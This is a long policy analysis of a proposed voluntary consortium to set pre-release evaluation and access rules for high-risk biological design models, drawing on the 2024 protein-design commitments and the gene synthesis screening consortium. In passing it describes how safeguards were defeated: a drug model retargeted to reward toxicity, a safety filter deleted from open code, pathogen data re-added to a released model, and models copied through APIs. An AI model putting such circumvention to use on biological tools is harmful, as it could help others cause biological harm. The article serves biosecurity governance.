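# A voluntary consortium to set release requirements for high-risk biological design models

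## Biological design models and the idea of a release consortium

A biological design model is an AI system that learns from biological data, such as protein and genome sequences, and predicts or designs biological parts. Researchers use these models to develop vaccines, antibodies and new materials. Some of the models might also help someone make a more dangerous pathogen or toxin, and developers often publish them in full online. One proposed response is a voluntary consortium in which the universities, companies and nonprofits that build the models would agree on what each must do before releasing a high-risk one.

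### What the models take in and give out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. The order of the letters largely determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the letters. RFdiffusion, from protein designer David Baker's group, generates a new shape to meet a requirement, such as binding a particular target. Evo and Evo 2 work on DNA and can generate a sequence as long as a small genome.

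ProGen is a protein language model trained on natural protein sequences to predict the next amino acid in a chain, much as a text model predicts the next word. Its developers used it for a harmless design task, generating new lysozymes, which are enzymes that break open the cell walls of bacteria and occur naturally in tears and egg white. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the new enzymes worked about as well as natural ones in the laboratory, even though some shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural proteins.

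A chatbot learns mainly from text and produces text, so it can explain what a lysozyme is or suggest why an experiment failed. A biological design model produces a sequence or a structure without an explanation, so its user needs enough training to pose the problem and judge the answer. Biological design models can also be much cheaper to train. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, at about $10,000 in 2023 prices, for four weeks on eight graphics processors. It cites a reported $63 million for GPT-4. A university group can afford $10,000, which is one reason developers are scattered across many laboratories and countries.

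A company can train a chatbot to refuse a request that describes a harmful aim, but a request to a protein model may be only a string of letters or a set of coordinates, with no stated aim. Chan and colleagues argue that the usual training methods transfer poorly to biological models.

General-purpose models and biological design models are also increasingly used together. AI agents are general-purpose models that plan and carry out tasks with other software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how agents may come to run several biological tools in sequence, from experimental planning to laboratory automation. Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude has already designed protein binders autonomously, and laboratory tests confirmed them. If an agent can supply the expertise a user lacks, the difficulty of operating a biological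 design model offers less protection than it once did.

### From a design to a harm

Good biological models are hard to separate from bad ones because the same prediction is often both useful and dangerous. In *Bio x AI*, a collection of policy memos from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose write that a tool that predicts which viral mutations make a vaccine better targeted can very likely also identify the mutations that let a virus escape the vaccine. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, made the same point about biological information generally in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), saying that what goes into a weapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine.

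Switching a model from beneficial to harmful use sometimes takes very little work. Researchers took a generative model for drug discovery, which was normally set to penalize toxicity, and changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including both known agents and new ones. This model designed chemicals and produced only a list of candidates, but a biological model with an adjustable objective has the same weakness.

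A list or a sequence on a screen can't harm anyone until someone turns it into physical material, usually by ordering synthetic DNA, and then grows it, tests it and corrects what fails. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen from end to end and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. Designing such a pathogen takes much more than designing a protein that folds as intended. Chan and colleagues point out that it would need efficient replication in its host, transmissibility, virulence and probably several other traits at once.

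The strength of the laboratory barrier is disputed. In a randomized study of 153 people, chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete tasks that modeled parts of a virology workflow, although novices who used them got somewhat further. That study tested only chatbots and novices, whereas Moulange and colleagues expected misuse of biological design models to come first from well-resourced, technically competent groups, for whom laboratory skill is less of an obstacle. Evo and Evo 2 have generated complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these genomes were viable when researchers built them.

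Some protein designers conclude that controls belong at the point where a design becomes physical. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, accepts their premise but disputes the conclusion. At present, a user may have to make and test many candidates to find one that works, but this barrier will shrink as designs become more reliable. Rivera also thinks catching a threat at the design stage is more effective than waiting for physical harm. The case for controlling release rests largely on Rivera's argument, so it depends on a forecast of how quickly the models will improve.

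### Release options, from open to closed

A developer's control over a trained model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and the accompanying code can run the model privately and fine-tune it by training it further on data they choose.

The most open option is to post the weights for anyone to download. The developer controls the model until then and can, for example, leave hazardous biological data out of the training set, but it cannot control what users do afterwards.

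The next form of access is through an application programming interface (API). Users send requests over the internet to a model that stays on its host's computers, and they receive only the results. According to Rivera, the developer can still monitor inputs and outputs, limit usage and prevent further training. It can also cut off a user who behaves suspiciously. The developer may open the API to everyone, or first check who a user is and whether the intended work is legitimate, a process known as user verification or "know your customer".

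A developer can restrict access further by admitting only a few chosen researchers, as Google DeepMind does with its protein-design model AlphaProteo. It can also publish a database of finished predictions, which gives outsiders results but doesn't let them request new ones, or it can release nothing. Even if it releases nothing, insiders can leak the model's weights and intruders can steal them. An API doesn't fully prevent copying either, since researchers have rebuilt approximate copies of image and language models from their outputs alone.

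Most developers of biological models release them with few restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. It also cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Chan and colleagues report 57 top tools in what appears to be the same study, so the 61.5% represents about eight of thirteen tools. These numbers are small, but they do not suggest that developers hold back the riskier models.

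Open models are valuable because other scientists can check them, build on them and adapt them to their own problems. An API rules out most of that adaptation, and running one takes servers and staff that most academic groups cannot pay for. For these reasons, and because experts have not agreed on which capabilities are dangerous, Rivera judged that managed access was not the right control for the models of 2025. Rivera allowed that models of the near future might warrant it.

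### Why open weights cannot be recalled

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone switch to a safer version. Users can also tamper with the safeguards that came with the model. Moulange and colleagues note that a user could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, by deleting one line of code.

Leaving dangerous data out of training is a stronger safeguard than a filter, which a user can remove by deleting a line of code. It still fails against someone who has both the missing data and the model's weights. The developers of Evo 2 left out the sequences of viruses known to infect humans. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes an example raised at a meeting, in which a user put pathogen data back in and made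 the altered model available within a month of Evo 2's publication.

A developer that starts with an API and later finds the model harmless can still publish the weights, after delaying other people's research by some months. But if it publishes the weights first and later finds a danger, it has no remedy. This asymmetry is the main reason to test a model before release, when all the options are still available.

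### The proposal in its parts

The proposed consortium would combine five practices. Members would first agree on a baseline, the minimum each would do before releasing a high-risk model. The baseline would require a pre-release evaluation to test for capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could materially help cause large-scale biological harm. A model that shows such a capability would get a closed release, which lets outsiders use the model but not obtain its weights. They would use it through a secure API with identity checks. Finally, members could share weights, data or code with approved institutions under stated conditions and oversight.

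Suppose a university laboratory trains a model to predict how mutations help a virus escape antibodies. It runs the agreed tests, and the model does well enough to cause concern. The laboratory keeps the weights and lets vaccine researchers with verified identities query the model through an API. One group needs to fine-tune the model on its own measurements, which the API does not allow. If that group's institution has approval, it receives the weights on condition that it secures them and reports how it uses them. Without this supervised sharing, closed release would prevent such researchers from fine-tuning the model.

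In this example the laboratory tests its own model and makes its own decision. "Decentralized" means that each member applies the baseline itself, without needing permission from a central office. Moulange and colleagues list licensing as a separate option, in which a government would require developers to prove that they meet certain standards before training or releasing certain high-risk models, and could refuse permission. A consortium can set conditions for membership and perhaps expel a member that breaks them, but it has no power over a developer that never joined.

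Legislation can also work without licenses. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks, and a voluntary code explains how they can comply. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside that requirement. In the United States, Pannu (2025) asked Congress in written testimony to let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define the narrow set of biological models that pose risks to society. A consortium would have to write that definition itself, but it could start without waiting for a legislature and could admit members from several countries with different laws.

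One weakness of self-application is that two members may read the same baseline differently. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that even companies under the same legal duty produce biological evaluations that are hard to compare, because their methods and reporting formats vary. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described expert reviews of a sensitive report in which opinions varied widely with each reviewer's tolerance for risk. Nick Sofroniew of the protein-model company EvolutionaryScale said that his company's reviewers agreed fairly easily when asked to consider concrete, immediate risks and leave hypothetical ones aside. These two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they suggest that a baseline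 should define the risks reviewers are to consider as precisely as it defines the tests.

### Where the idea comes from

No single founding document for this proposal has been found. Its parts appear in several places, and many of them were published by the end of 2023. Moulange and colleagues come closest to the full proposal. Their 25 measures include a set of voluntary commitments under which leading developers would evaluate models before release and withhold the weights until the evaluation was complete. They list API access, user verification and shared hosting for models as separate measures, and they expect governments to pay for the hosting. The seven measures they consider especially promising include evaluations, API access, user verification and shared hosting, but not voluntary commitments.

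The FAS memos, announced in FAS's *The Biorevolution is Underway* on December 12, 2023, contain other parts of the idea. Oliver Crook's memo on self-governance is the closest to the decentralized element. Developers would complete a checklist during research, development and deployment, and a small committee at each institution would review it and recommend changes. However, the US National Institutes of Health would lead the effort, and the memo doesn't require anyone to keep weights closed. Samuel Curtis proposed a cloud service, funded by the US government and open to researchers worldwide, through which developers could offer secure access to their models. This would address the problem of cost, but public servants would run the infrastructure.

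Later proposals give more detailed access rules. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out tiers of access based on a tool's risk and a user's legitimacy. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes relying on research institutions as trusted parties for checking users.

As of late 2026, no consortium that combines these practices appears to exist. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) uses the term "global consortium" for the protein designers who signed a public pledge that year, but their pledge to evaluate models is narrower than a common rule on releasing them. The nearest new body is a working group on biological evaluations that NTI launched with the AI safety organization Concordia AI. It includes experts from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to its overview (NTI, 2026),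 the group will not certify evaluations of individual models or make release decisions for participants.

The Cabinet Office announced Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab on October 24 (*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The lab has far more money, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. Its purpose is defensive research, such as detecting biological threats and speeding up vaccines, and the announced plans do not include rules for releasing models.

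## The 2024 commitments of protein designers

The pledge that protein designers published in March 2024 is probably the closest thing to a shared baseline for biological design models. The pledge, Responsible AI x Biodesign's *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), contains ten voluntary commitments, and builders of several leading models have signed it. The signatories agreed to evaluate their software and to buy DNA carefully, but they did not agree on conditions for releasing a model.

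### From a summit to a statement

On October 25, 2023, the Institute for Protein Design, David Baker's center at the University of Washington, held a summit in Seattle on the responsible use of AI in protein design. The guests included academics from several countries and officials from the White House science office, according to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023). Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the organizers explicitly modeled the summit on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up guidelines for the safe use of recombinant DNA.

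Ten people then wrote the text, including Haydon, Andrew Hebbeler of the vaccine funder CEPI (the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations), and Jeffrey Gray, who directs Rosetta Commons. Rosetta Commons is itself a consortium, which Baker and former members of his laboratory founded in 2003. Scientists from more than 100 academic and company laboratories now use or contribute to its protein-modeling software, and RoseTTAFold and RFdiffusion were developed there. The drafters presented the statement at the group's winter conference in Boston on March 8, 2024, so their first audience was largely the people whose work it concerned.

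### What the ten commitments ask

Each commitment is one sentence, followed by a list of possible ways to carry it out, from which signatories choose. This freedom matters most for the commitment on evaluation, in which they agree to evaluate their design software continuously and to seek to identify and reduce all meaningful risks. Testing a model before release, fixing any problems found and limiting its release if risks remain are only listed as suggestions. The principles earlier in the document are firmer and require developers to assess and mitigate risks before sharing software widely. Someone who tested a model only after posting it would breach the principle, though arguably not the commitment.

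The commitment on buying DNA is much more precise. Signatories will buy only from suppliers that show they follow industry-standard screening, and anyone with access to a laboratory's purchase records could check whether it complied. The drafters also suggest that journals could require such screening for publication.

Signatories also agree to report concerning research practices, such as an intention to use protein design for harm. The text refers to "appropriate authorities" without naming any, and compliance is hard to check because an unreported concern leaves no record. From their wording, most of the other commitments also seem hard to check.

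| Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Do research that benefits society and refrain from research likely to cause overall harm | No, because people will disagree about what is harmful overall |
| 2. Support preparation for outbreaks and other emergencies | Hardly, because almost any contribution counts |
| 3. Buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | Yes, from purchase records |
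| 4. Support better DNA screening | Hardly, because almost any contribution counts |
| 5. Evaluate design software continuously and reduce meaningful risks | Partly: a published evaluation is visible, but the text sets no test or pass mark |
| 6. Support better evaluation methods | Hardly, because almost any contribution counts |
| 7. Review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Partly: outsiders can learn that a meeting took place, but not necessarily what it covered |
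| 8. Report concerning research practices | No, because silence looks the same as having nothing to report |
| 9. Communicate the benefits and risks of research | Partly: papers and software releases either contain such a discussion or do not, but its quality is a matter of opinion |
| 10. Revise the commitments as needed and share them with newcomers | Partly: changes to the text are public |

*Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, an early commentary, criticized the commitments for containing many general principles but relatively few concrete actions. It also suggested that the commitments might reassure the public and forestall burdensome regulation. If so, researchers had a reason to sign even without changing how they worked.

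### Who signed, and in what capacity

Only individuals sign the commitments. The list of signatories is for researchers who actively develop AI for predicting or designing biological molecules, and a separate list of supporters is open to anyone. More than 100 researchers had signed at the launch. A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 signatories from 28 countries, although two of the people it named appear on the supporters' list. The latest dated list, from April 24, 2025, has 186 signatories. Cherian and Hebbeler of CEPI give a larger figure, "over 250", in *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*, but it includes supporters.

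The signatories include Baker and Frances Arnold, both Nobel laureates in chemistry, and Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, whose teams built Evo. Scientists at Microsoft, Moderna, Novo Nordisk and Ginkgo Bioworks have also signed, as have six researchers at institutions in China. No one from Google DeepMind signed early on, but two of its researchers had signed by April 2025.

The organizers told GeekWire that a signature implies no endorsement by the signer's employer. The drug developer Generate:Biomedicines accordingly describes several of its senior staff as "individual signatories" in *Responsible Use of AI* (2026). This distinction matters less for a professor, who can usually decide whether to post the laboratory's own model, than for a scientist at a company, who may have to persuade managers who have made no commitment. Because the proposed consortium would include companies, institutional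 membership would be a real change from the 2024 commitments.

### How far the text goes toward a release rule

The statement's principles make scientific openness the starting point for any decision on release. Developers should limit access and distribution when a model presents risks that are "meaningful and unresolved", and should disclose those risks to appropriate audiences. But the drafters did not define a meaningful risk or say how access should be limited, and they did not mention APIs, identity checks or the transfer of weights to approved institutions. A signatory could therefore keep a worrying model's weights private or post them behind a registration form, and claim either way to have followed the principle.

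The drafters also warned against overstating risks or using them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science. A consortium that told members to withhold model weights would have to answer that objection from many of the people it hoped to recruit.

Nobody checks compliance. The organizers told GeekWire at the launch that they did not intend to enforce the commitments, and the statement has no procedure for hearing complaints or removing signatories. The commitment to report concerns covers harmful intent and violations of law but does not mention breaches of the statement. A signatory who posted an untested model would risk little more than colleagues' disapproval.

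This looseness probably made the statement easier to sign, especially for researchers who could not commit their employers. Haydon called implementation "the next and most important step" and expected researchers to work closely with funders, publishers and policymakers. Unlike the organizers, funders can refuse a grant and publishers can refuse a paper.

### What researchers told the US standards agency

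Late in 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for advice on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. Four researchers associated with Rosetta Commons replied on December 3 with *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a roundtable, a workshop and a survey. Gray endorsed the reply, but it was not an official position of Rosetta Commons.

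The survey gives a rare view of opinion in the field. It drew at most 54 responses to any question, about three-quarters of them from people at a single European conference. Roughly half of those who answered had seen at least one published article whose safety or security implications concerned them. Respondents were widely divided on whether such concerns sometimes justify limiting access to protein-design tools. Most did not find developers' stated reasons for past restrictions credible.

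When Google DeepMind published AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of small changes in human proteins, it withheld the weights and cited potentially unsafe uses. Some researchers suspected that it also had commercial motives. A small survey of volunteers cannot measure how common this distrust is, but a consortium would have to deal with it. Members would leave less room for suspicion if they set the threshold for a closed release before anyone had seen a model's results.

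Curtis and colleagues looked for existing evaluations and found little consistency. No survey respondent described assessing a model for risk, although some had checked individual designed proteins for problems such as toxicity. The survey did not single out developers, so many respondents may only have used models that others built. The reply identifies four models whose developers examined their risks: Evo, AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Protein Set Transformer. Protein Set Transformer, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is a model for studying viral genomes. Its developers calculated what share of the viruses in the training data infect humans and other mammals, checked the data against two watchlists, and asked independent experts to consider the tool's impact before they released the code and weights.

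The methods in the four cases ranged from expert interviews to measurements of how well a model predicted viral fitness. As far as Curtis and colleagues knew, no developer had decided in advance what result would require protections. Without that decision, a developer can run a thorough evaluation, find something troubling and still be free to release the model as planned.

To start evaluation earlier, the authors proposed that researchers commit to an evaluation plan before building a model, as scientists in other fields preregister a study before collecting data. Federal agencies could supply standard tools and expert advice, and funders could favor applicants who used them. These ideas would fit a decentralized consortium well, since each laboratory would still do its own assessment.

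In their reply, Curtis and colleagues were much more skeptical of closed release. Besides the loss of reproducibility, they pointed to research that requires access to a model's internal workings. One group, for example, designed new proteins by running AlphaFold's network in reverse, which an API that returned only finished predictions would not have allowed. Curtis and colleagues also warned that if a small academic group could not run access controls, requiring them could make its model unavailable to everyone. They accepted that identity checks might sometimes be warranted, provided that someone outside the laboratory supported the checks and that the checks did not stop other researchers from developing the model further. Supervised sharing could meet the second condition, at least for researchers at approved institutions.

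The reply's reassurance that general-purpose language models were unlikely to change much about the threat from a knowledgeable or determined person is now outdated. It cited a test in which GPT-4 wrote a protein-design protocol that mostly repeated existing tutorials, with mistakes. General-purpose models have since moved well beyond that, as Claude's autonomous design of working protein binders shows.

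### Whether signatories release models differently

The four cases do not establish that the statement changed anyone's release decision, since careful developers evidently took precautions whether or not they had signed. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei) from its training data, and they first described the model in February 2024, shortly before the statement appeared. Google DeepMind consulted outside experts on AlphaFold 3 that spring, although none of its researchers had been among the early signatories. None of the three researchers who wrote the Protein Set Transformer paper is on the April 2025 list of signatories.

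EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 is the best candidate for a release that the statement influenced. The company released an open version of the model a few months after the statement, having removed viral and toxin data from its training set. This was consistent with the statement, but Alexander Rives, one of the company's founders, had helped to write it, so it may have described what the company already planned to do.

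The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* gives two examples of what the pledge's signatories commit to: reporting concerning practices and buying DNA from suppliers that screen. It describes no model that the institute withheld or restricted because of the pledge. A convincing test of the pledge's effect would compare releases by signatories with those by similar laboratories that did not sign, before and after March 2024.

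### The January 2025 workshop

The statement did lead to further work. Samuel Curtis, one of its drafters, became Rosetta Commons' first biosecurity fellow in May 2024. He collected scientists' views and helped Gray write teaching material on biosecurity for protein-design courses at Johns Hopkins University. His fellowship ended with a workshop in Washington on January 10, 2025, meant to help put the commitments into practice. About 40 people attended in person, according to Rosetta Commons (2025). Rosetta Commons advertised for a second fellow in June 2025.

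The organizers published their recommendations the same month. In *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025) focused on DNA screening that can handle AI-designed sequences, study of the risks and benefits of design capabilities, and regular contact between scientists and policymakers. None of these is a release rule, though studying which capabilities are risky would help anyone writing one.

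CEPI, which helped organize the workshop, has gone further by building safeguards into its own AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, during development. CEPI chose to do this for its own system, and the 2024 statement could not have required it.

### When a design becomes a hazard

The workshop's emphasis on screening follows from the statement's argument that a designed protein cannot harm anyone until someone physically produces it, which makes the manufacture of synthetic DNA a key checkpoint. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew a stronger conclusion when he signed as a supporter. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, he recommended controlling the protein synthesis machines and their firmware, "not the AI research itself".

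This position has practical advantages. A few companies in a few countries dominate the supply of complex synthetic genes, whereas a university group can build a biological design model cheaply. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint, and estimates that meaningfully reducing the risk would require roughly 80% of commercial suppliers to screen their orders. Screening applies regardless of the software a customer used, so it can catch designs from models whose developers never joined a consortium. It also leaves scientists free to share their models.

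Screening tools mostly compare an order with databases of known threats. Curtis and colleagues put a high priority on screening, but they expected existing tools to become less able to recognize dangerous sequences as protein design improved. Some of ProGen's lysozymes, for example, worked despite differing greatly in sequence from any natural protein. A toxin redesigned to that extent might not resemble anything in a database.

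This concession strengthens Rivera's case for acting at the design stage. If the later checkpoint weakens as models improve, DNA suppliers may be unable to replace the protection a developer provides by restricting a dangerous model. Rivera also wanted any restriction to be proportionate, because the same tools contribute to vaccines, crops and medicines.

Defenders of screening answer that it can improve too. A supplier could predict an unfamiliar protein's structure and check whether it would bind to the same target in the body as a known toxin. Curtis and colleagues point out that openly available design models help researchers build such defenses. Participants in a forum described in NTI's *Risky Business* discussed having design tools record information about their use, which DNA suppliers could consult when judging orders.

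The disagreement is largely about whether screening will keep pace with design. If it does, closed release hinders researchers a good deal and adds little safety. If screening falls behind, suppliers can upgrade their tools later, but developers cannot withdraw published weights. Experts at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favored using both access controls on models and screening of DNA orders. That is sensible, but it does not settle how much openness to give up through access controls. A consortium could limit the burden on researchers by reserving closed release for models that can produce dangerous designs a DNA supplier would probably fail to recognize.

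## The gene synthesis companies' consortium

In November 2009, five competing gene synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen orders and customers in the same way, although no law required it. The IGSC is the closest working precedent for a consortium on model release, because its members share a safety baseline and each applies it to its own sales. Leading synthesis companies have since asked for laws that make screening mandatory, largely because competitors can skip voluntary checks.

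### Five competitors agree on a protocol

The risk had been clear since 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s for gene synthesis companies to use voluntarily. The IGSC's founders were Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. A separate industry group, the IASB, already had a very similar protocol, so the five companies did not have to write theirs from scratch.

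The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) posted draft guidance for DNA suppliers on November 27, 2009, eight days after the IGSC announced itself. The companies already had a protocol when HHS published the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), the following October. That guidance was also voluntary.

*Double-Edged DNA*, an early article on the problem in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to update when the technology changes. It instead favored voluntary guidelines or industry best practices, with government policies that encourage companies to follow them.

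### How a company handles an order

The IGSC's Harmonized Screening Protocol has five parts: checking the sequence, checking the customer, keeping records, refusing and reporting orders, and complying with regulations.

A company first screens the ordered sequence by comparing it with the Regulated Pathogen Database, which the consortium compiles from sequences and organisms that are subject to government control or licensing, and with at least one large public collection, such as GenBank. It also compares the protein that the DNA would encode with entries in protein databases. In 2009 the Regulated Pathogen Database was still unfinished, so the founders used their own databases.

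Software flags the matches, and a human expert reviews them. According to Epstein and colleagues, the expert accepts the order, accepts it subject to further review of the customer, or rejects it. The second option matters because many people order pathogen genes for good reasons, such as developing a vaccine or a diagnostic test.

When an order is flagged, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019), members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, nonprofit research institutions and industrial laboratories that can show they do legitimate research. A university vaccine group could receive a gene from a regulated virus once the company had confirmed the group and its project, but a private individual could not. The proposed consortium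 would apply much the same test to institutions requesting restricted weights.

Finally, the company keeps a record of each order, and refuses and reports any that fail the checks. The protocol could not make any of this a legal duty. In 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) noted that HHS advised suppliers to report worrying orders to the FBI, but no law required them to act. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) also noted that the HHS guidance and the IGSC protocol differed, so even conscientious suppliers had to reconcile two baselines.

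The IGSC revised the protocol in 2017 and announced the new version in January 2018. *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018) describes updated procedures for evaluating sequences, vetting customers and handling data, which would also keep members in line with the HHS guidance. As of 2019, this was the only update since the protocol first appeared. HHS did not finish revising its guidance until 2023. The voluntary rules changed sooner than the official ones, but eight years between versions would be far too long for biological design models, so a release consortium would need a fixed schedule for reviewing its baseline.

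### Membership and the 80 percent figure

The IGSC began as a trade organization and became a not-for-profit California corporation in 2015, according to the IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives*. It now has 36 member companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA or make benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in a customer's laboratory. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis, reports that companies earning more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can become voting members. Smaller companies, nonprofits and academic institutions can join without a vote.

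A release consortium could not copy that voting rule. Universities develop some of the most capable biological design models and may earn nothing from them, so tying votes to revenue would exclude many of the developers whose cooperation matters most.

The same legal analysis puts the members' share of the global market at about 80%. IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the 2009 founding announcement, gave the same figure for the five original members, and it came from the companies themselves. The trade publication GEN reported it that year as a share of all synthesized genes. The consortium has since grown to 36 companies. The market has changed too, so the figure could have been right both times, but it is safer to treat it as the industry's estimate than as a measurement.

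When the IGSC began, its founders claimed to account for four-fifths of production, but they were only about a tenth of the world's 40 to 50 gene synthesis companies. Someone with a harmful purpose needs only one willing supplier, however small, so the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio counts companies instead of market share. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets 2030 as the date for reaching the 80% of suppliers that *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* called for, and counts only companies that screen customers as well as orders.

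A company can follow the screening protocol without joining the IGSC, so some of the 20% of the market outside the consortium may also be screened.

### Who pays for screening

Screening costs money, delays some orders, and occasionally requires a company to turn a customer away. Gammack, who heads a company that makes synthetic DNA, describes these burdens from experience in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A supplier that skips screening avoids them and may also win orders that a more careful competitor has delayed or refused.

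This is a free-rider problem. When a company screens, everyone is safer, including competitors that don't screen, but that company pays the whole cost. The problem gets worse as more companies join, because each of the remaining suppliers that don't screen can pick up more of the customers who dislike questions.

The IGSC offsets some of the cost with benefits that only members receive. *Screening State of Play*, an interview study of DNA suppliers, found that members valued access to the Regulated Pathogen Database, which saves them from building their own. They can report suspicious orders through a consortium-wide system and learn from one another how policies are changing, which seemed especially useful to new companies. IGSC members were overrepresented among those interviewed, so the study provides less evidence about why other companies stay out.

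A release consortium could offer similar benefits. A small university laboratory might join for ready-made evaluations, expert reviewers and a shared API, none of which it could easily afford alone. Companies might care more about reputation. In both cases, the benefits would have to outweigh the citations, collaborators or customers that a developer loses by keeping its weights closed.

### Checking that members comply

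Gammack calls the IGSC "largely an honor system". Companies agreed on how a responsible supplier should behave and asked one another to comply. He doesn't think this is enough in an industry where one supplier's failure can undo everyone else's work.

Even an honest company's software may miss a dangerous sequence or flag so many harmless ones that reviewers stop paying attention. An IGSC working group tried to make accuracy measurable by building a prototype set of sequences for testing companies' screening systems. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that this was difficult because biological risks are so varied and definitions of risk are ambiguous. The companies must agree on which sequences a good system should flag before anyone can judge a result wrong.

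Part of the work on common definitions and standards takes place at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that also controls access to some restricted research data. IBBIS maintains the Common Mechanism, an open-source screening tool. Shared software makes screening cheaper for small suppliers and more consistent across companies, since two companies that run the same version on the same order should get the same flags. Tessa Alexanian, who spent several years building the tool and promoting it internationally, moved to Sentinel Bio in November 2026 to lead its work on DNA security.

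In March 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, which sets quality and production requirements for makers of synthetic genes, including requirements on biosecurity. It applies to gene fragments, genes and genomes of up to 10 million base pairs (ISO, 2024). Buyers can ask for compliance with the standard in a contract, whether or not the supplier belongs to the IGSC.

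### Competition law

Any agreement among competitors about what they will refuse to supply could violate competition law, because both the US and the EU restrict agreements in which rivals limit output or jointly shut out customers. Safety standards can be lawful, but a court may consider whether they go further than safety requires and whether they keep competitors out.

The IGSC's protocol deals with safety, not prices, and outsiders are free to follow it. Each company also reviews its own orders. These features probably help the IGSC here. The shared reporting of suspicious orders looks more delicate, because rivals exchange information about customers.

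A release consortium would have to take more care. Its members would be agreeing to withhold model weights that some of them would otherwise give away. Several might then charge for API access to the same models, and a competitor could argue that the safety rule had created a profitable restriction. It would help to decentralize decisions, publish the criteria, and let any developer that meets them join. The founders would still need legal advice before settling the terms, particularly if they planned to expel members or refuse to work with outsiders.

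### From guidance to conditions on funding

The US government began to use its power as a funder to turn its advice into rules. It first revised the 2010 guidance, which addressed only providers of double-stranded DNA. HHS asked for comments in 2020 and published a draft in April 2022 addressed to "Providers and Users of Synthetic Oligonucleotides" (short strands of DNA or RNA). The draft covered more products and included customers for the first time.

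In 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers who received federal money for life sciences would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. On May 5, 2025, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, and Epstein and colleagues described the future of screening after that as uncertain.

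The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it in detail. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers must also screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the screening systems and the suppliers. This addresses two of the IGSC's main weaknesses. The phase-in runs until October 2027.

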